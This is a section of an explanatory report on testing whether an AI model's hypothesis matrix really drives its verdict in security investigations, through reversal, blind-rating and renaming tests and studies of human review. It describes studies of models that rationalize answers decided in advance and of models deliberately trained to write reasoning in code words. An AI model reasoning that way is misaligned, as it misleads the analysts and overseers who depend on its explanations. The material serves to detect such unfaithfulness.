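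*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) reaches the related theoretical conclusion that removing the written reasoning does not hurt performance on tasks a model can complete in a single pass, such as classification and routing. Dismissing a familiar false alarm may be such a task, so the model could reach its verdict without the explanation attached to it. An attribution that combines many unfamiliar items is probably closer to the science questions. Both comparisons are inferences, since neither work tested investigations.

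How hard a case is also depends on the model. Within the DeepSeek-R1 family, the answers to recall questions became readable earlier in the reasoning of larger models, and only in the second half for the smallest. A case that one model has to work through the matrix to decide may be easy enough for a stronger one to decide immediately. But DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS differed on the same science questions, which shows that size and difficulty alone don't determine whether a model decides before it reasons. A builder would therefore have to test each model on the kind of case it will handle.

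## Testing whether the matrix determined the verdict

To find out whether a model used its matrix, a builder has to change something and see whether the verdict changes too. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a survey of ways to grade medical reasoning, recommends a similar approach because grading the text alone can't measure faithfulness. The six tests below need only some closed cases and the workflow's software.

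| Test | Input | Expected result | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recount | The finished matrix and the written verdict | The verdict matches the ranking that code calculates from the cells | A model that chose the verdict first and fitted the cells to it also passes |
| Cell reversal | The matrix with a decisive cell reversed; only the final step runs again | The verdict changes to match the new ranking | A model may follow an edited matrix without having needed the original |
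| Record reversal | The case with a decisive log record reversed; everything runs again | The ratings for that record change, and so does the verdict if the scoring rule requires it | The model may react to the record directly and ignore the matrix |
| Blind rating | The evidence and hypotheses, without the verdict | A second run gives nearly the same ratings | Both runs may share a bias |
| Renaming | The hypotheses in a new order, under neutral names | The ratings and verdict stay the same | Other details may still identify a famous suspect |
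| Unrelated evidence | The hypotheses with evidence from another case | Most ratings are neutral and no hypothesis leads | The model may notice the mismatch and be careful only then |

Model outputs vary from run to run, so the builder should first rerun each case unchanged a few times. Only differences larger than this variation are meaningful.

### Changing the matrix

The recount is easy if the final step writes its verdict as a hypothesis identifier in a separate field. Code can then count the cases where that field does not match the ranking, including those where the field contains a single hypothesis but the ranking has a tie for first place.

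A cell reversal is fairest when analysts could reasonably rate the cell either way, as with the foreign login in the stolen-files case. Changing its I to a C ties the two hypotheses, so the verdict should change from "outsider" to "undecided". If the builder instead reverses a rating that the evidence plainly supports, the model may reasonably follow the evidence and keep its verdict.

A case should pass only if the verdict matched the matrix both before and after the edit. When Somov and colleagues had models check statements against tables, the answers matched the edited structure 48% of the time on average, but matched both before and after the edit only 22% of the time. Checking only the edited version would have made the models appear more than twice as faithful.

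Even a verdict that changes correctly doesn't show that the original one depended on the matrix. Cox and colleagues found that removing a model's reasoning changed at most 20% of its answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. The 18 include those with the anachronism questions, on which misleading reasoning had changed most answers. A builder can check whether the original verdict depended on the matrix by also running the final step without the matrix.

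If code calculates the ranking and the report has to follow it, the workflow passes the recount and the cell reversal automatically. The other four tests then matter more, because they can reveal problems in the ratings.

### Changing the evidence

A record reversal tests the whole workflow. In the stolen-files case, the builder could change the badge log to show that the employee was away from the office, and add a travel booking for the country the login came from. The foreign login would then fit the insider hypothesis. The builder also has to update anything derived from the changed records, or the model may be reacting to a contradiction in the file. The dependence field in the evidence ledger helps to find what needs updating.

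MamaBench, a precedent from medicine, uses pairs of patient descriptions in which one changed detail changes the correct diagnosis. *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026) describes a useful way to keep records for such pairs. Its system records the state of the affected condition and the decision the rules require, before and after each edit. For a matrix, the builder would record the expected rating and the expected verdict. The builder could then easily count two kinds of error, inertia (the verdict should change but doesn't) and over-flips (it changes but shouldn't).

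Reversing one fact at a time also shows which facts a model relies on. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) reports this kind of test on four models deciding whether to inspect safety evidence. Removing the cost of inspection changed between 91% and 100% of the selected decisions to skip inspection, depending on the model. Removing an obligation from the scenario changed none of GPT-5.5's 23 eligible decisions. An investigator could compare such results with the matrix. If the matrix shows the badge record is decisive but reversing it never changes the verdict, the model is relying on something else.

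*Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (2026) states that removing records may make a verdict unknown but must never reverse it, and that removing irrelevant records must not change it. The first rule suits verdicts that the records prove, but it is too strict for ACH. ACH ranks hypotheses by likelihood, so removing a strong item of evidence can legitimately put another hypothesis first. The second rule does apply to a matrix, and a builder can test it by adding ten irrelevant rows to a real case and checking that the verdict stays the same.

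In the full version of the unrelated-evidence test, all the rows come from another case. If the model marks most of them C, it is probably treating "doesn't contradict" as "would be expected". If the C's are mostly in one column, the model may favour that column's hypothesis whatever the evidence. A person should look through the rows first, because some may fit the current case by accident. For example, the resignation in the stolen-files case might seem relevant to the dismissed administrator in the ransomware case.

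### Hiding the verdict and the names

A blind rating can use the single-cell prompt, which already leaves out anything that hints at a verdict. The direction of the differences between the original and blind ratings matters more than their number. Suppose 12 of 100 cells differ, and in 11 of them the original rating is more favourable to the verdict. If each difference were equally likely to go either way, independently of the others, the chance of 11 or more favouring the verdict would be 13/4,096, or about 0.3%.

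Some workflows already rate the cells before any verdict exists, so a blind run would only repeat the original procedure. In that case, the builder can repeat the ratings with a different model or give two runs conflicting suggestions. If the builder tells the model in one run that investigators suspect group B, and in the other that they suspect an unrelated criminal, the differences between the ratings show how easily a suggestion affects the model.

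Renaming requires more preparation because the builder has to replace "Group A" with "Actor 1" in both the hypotheses and the evidence while keeping a description of each group's habits. Without that description, the model has no basis for treating the absence of stolen data as surprising for Group A. A stable verdict can still be wrong, since a model that always blames an outsider would pass the stability test. *Intelligence Without Integrity* therefore measures stability separately from accuracy, and a builder should report both.

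### An invented set of results

Suppose a builder has 100 closed cases that all pass the recount because the verdict matches the matrix. In each matrix, the builder reverses the cell that most separates the two leading hypotheses, then reruns only the final step. Under the scoring rule, 80 verdicts should change. In the other 20 cases, the leading hypothesis is too far ahead for one cell to change the verdict.

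| | Verdict changed | Verdict stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Change required | 30 | 50 |
| No change required | 0 | 20 |

The model changed its verdict to match the matrix in only 30 of the 80 cases that required a change, or 38%. With a sample of this size, the true rate is probably between 27% and 48%. If rerunning an unchanged case alters the verdict 5% of the time, about four of the 30 changes could be due to chance.

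These results suggest that the matrix played no part in many of the verdicts. Skewed ratings can't explain the 50 failures, because the builder set the ratings that should have changed the result. But the model may have used the matrix but added it up wrongly. To find out, the builder can rerun the 50 cases with the new totals and ranking printed above the matrix. If most verdicts still don't change, arithmetic errors don't explain most of the failures.

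Running the same 50 cases without the matrix would provide further confirmation. If the model reaches the same verdicts from the evidence alone, the matrix wasn't necessary. Renaming the hypotheses could then show what the model was using instead. For example, if replacing the suspects' names changes many verdicts, the model was probably relying on prior information about those names.

The same totals would be harder to interpret if they came from reversing a record, so the builder would have to check the affected rows. If the record changed but its ratings didn't, the model may be choosing ratings to fit a verdict. If the ratings changed but the verdict didn't, the model isn't basing the verdict on the matrix.

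### Why an early verdict proves little

A check that takes less work is to ask the model for a verdict before it fills in the matrix, then compare that verdict with the final one. But if the two agree, the model may have kept its first answer regardless of the evidence, or the first answer may have been right and the evidence confirmed it. On routine alerts, a model that reasons well should usually reach the same verdict both times.

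Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, interpret this agreement as a sign that models decide early. They interrupted models after each sentence of reasoning and made them answer at once. Qwen3-4B's answer changed at some point on only 32% of questions, and models choosing which tool to use rarely changed their choice.

Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) found in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* that models' early answers to mathematics problems are often placeholders. They asked for an answer at the same point in the same reasoning, using two different wordings of the request. The two answers differed 54% of the time in the first tenth of the reasoning and 16% of the time in the final third. When successive early answers first agreed, they were right 27.5% of the time, compared with 85.2% when the same models finished reasoning. An early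 verdict may therefore depend partly on how the builder asks for it.

Answers read from a model's internal state are also ambiguous. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) showed in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* that such readings can reflect the name a model is about to write instead of a settled choice. A model's prior beliefs also complicate the comparison. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that models with strong initial beliefs mostly gave the same answer with and without reasoning, but that unfaithful reasoning was more common when their beliefs were weak.

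An early verdict is informative when later evidence should overturn it. The builder can save the model's first answer, give the model a record with the evidence reversed, and check whether the final verdict changes to match.

### Measures from models trained to reason badly

Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, developed three measures of whether written reasoning affects an answer. Each compares the probability of the model's answer after its own reasoning (*p*) with the probability of the same answer after a change to that reasoning (*q*). Necessity, for which the change is to remove the reasoning, is:

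necessity = (log *p* − log *q*) / −(log *p* + log *q*)

If removing the reasoning lowers the answer's probability from 0.9 to 0.2, necessity is 0.88. If the probability stays the same, necessity is zero. Substantivity uses the same formula, while paraphrasability reverses the sign of the numerator, so a rewording that lowers the answer's probability gives a negative score.

| Measure | Change to the reasoning | Score for healthy reasoning | Possible version for a matrix |
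|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Remove it | Positive | Run the final step without the matrix |
| Paraphrasability | Reword it without changing the meaning | Near zero | Reword the reasons in the cells but keep the ratings |
| Substantivity | Replace it with equally long reasoning about another problem | Positive | Substitute a matrix of the same size from another case |

To check the measures, Liu and colleagues trained versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, to reason badly on three kinds of puzzle, using 5,000 examples of each. One version received the answer in its prompt and learned to write reasoning anyway, so its reasoning was a rationalization by design. Another learned to write reasoning about the wrong puzzle before giving the right answer, and a third learned to write its reasoning in code words. They compared these with a healthy version trained on ordinary reasoning.

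Each measure detected the fault it was designed to detect. As training progressed, necessity increasingly distinguished the rationalizing model from the healthy one. Substantivity did the same for the model that wrote about the wrong puzzle, and paraphrasability did so for the model that used code words, although the paraphrasability signal sometimes faded later in training.

A model that has the answer in its prompt is easier to detect than one that mildly prefers a famous suspect. The researchers also chose puzzles that a similar model rarely solved without reasoning. On an easy alert, the necessity score could be near zero because the model doesn't need to reason. Removing the reasoning can also inflate the score by disrupting a model that otherwise always has reasoning to work from.

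The formula has another weakness when the model is nearly certain. A fall in the verdict's probability from 0.99 to 0.98 gives a necessity of 0.34, although that change would almost never alter the verdict. A builder should look at the probabilities as well as the score. If the provider doesn't supply them, the builder can run the final step 20 times with the matrix and 20 times without it, and compare how often each verdict appears.

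The necessity and substantivity tests suit a matrix best, because they show whether the verdict depends on having a matrix at all and on having the right one. Paraphrasability is less useful, since the ratings are already fixed letters. Necessity can also be tested by removing individual rows. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* describes an experiment in which Afolabi and colleagues removed one step of medical reasoning at a time and counted a step as causal only if the answer changed. Removing one row at a time from a matrix would miss two rows that are each enough to support the verdict, so the builder should remove pairs of rows too.

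### What a human reviewer can check

Someone who can read the evidence and knows the organisation has to judge whether a rating is right, because none of these tests can establish that. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes a security operations centre where an AI companion gathers evidence and drafts reports, but analysts make the final decision because it depends on local knowledge.

Reviewing a hundred cells at 30 seconds each would take 50 minutes. A reviewer with less time should open the original records behind the rows that separate the two leading hypotheses, then consider whether the matrix is missing an explanation. Fluent writing can lead a busy reviewer to give a confident report more weight than its evidence deserves.

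The most relevant experiment, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), is by a Microsoft researcher testing the company's own product. In it, 167 security analysts each judged 25 emails that employees had reported as suspicious. One group saw the agent's verdict and a short rationale for each email, and a control group did not. The researchers planted two wrong verdicts with plausible rationales in each set. When the agent wrongly called a malicious email harmless, 46% of the analysts who saw its verdict missed the attack, compared with 17% of the control group. When it wrongly called a harmless email malicious, the difference was small enough to be chance (54% against 48%).

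Some of this deference was reasonable, because the analysts knew that about 95% of the agent's harmless verdicts were right. They also cleared more of the emails that were harmless, 86% against 65%. Bono concludes that the agent should close emails it judges harmless itself, since analysts mostly agree with it anyway. But the result means that requiring a person to approve dismissals is weak protection if the reviewer sees the agent's verdict first.

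The form of the explanation may affect how well people judge an AI answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave people difficult science problems with AI answers, half of which were wrong. Participants who saw only the answers accepted 57% of them, while those who also saw an explanation in favour of each answer accepted 66%. With arguments for and against each answer, acceptance stayed at 57%, but the share of correct judgements rose from 54% to 60%. Each condition had only 25 participants and none were experts, but the result is mildly encouraging for a matrix, which also shows evidence on both sides.

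More structure doesn't necessarily make mistakes easier to find. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) reports a study of 50 people in which the most popular format was a plan followed by its execution. Participants found the planted error in 57% of flawed examples in that format, and in 95.5% of those written as plain step-by-step reasoning. They also raised fewer false alarms with the plain version. The study did not include a matrix.

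Omissions were the reasoning errors that participants in *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) detected least often, and those who missed an error trusted the model almost as much as when its reasoning was sound. In an investigation, an omission could be a missing hypothesis or a log that nobody searched. Software can help by listing the hypotheses that the model dropped and the sources it didn't check.

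The reviewer should also rate the decisive rows from the original records before the software reveals the model's ratings or verdict. Three rows and four hypotheses make 12 ratings, which would take about six minutes at the same pace. Comparing the two sets of ratings provides a blind test against a human, who is less likely than a second run of the model to share its biases. If the matrix is editable, like the one Vink and colleagues built, the reviewer can also exclude a doubtful row and see whether the verdict still holds.
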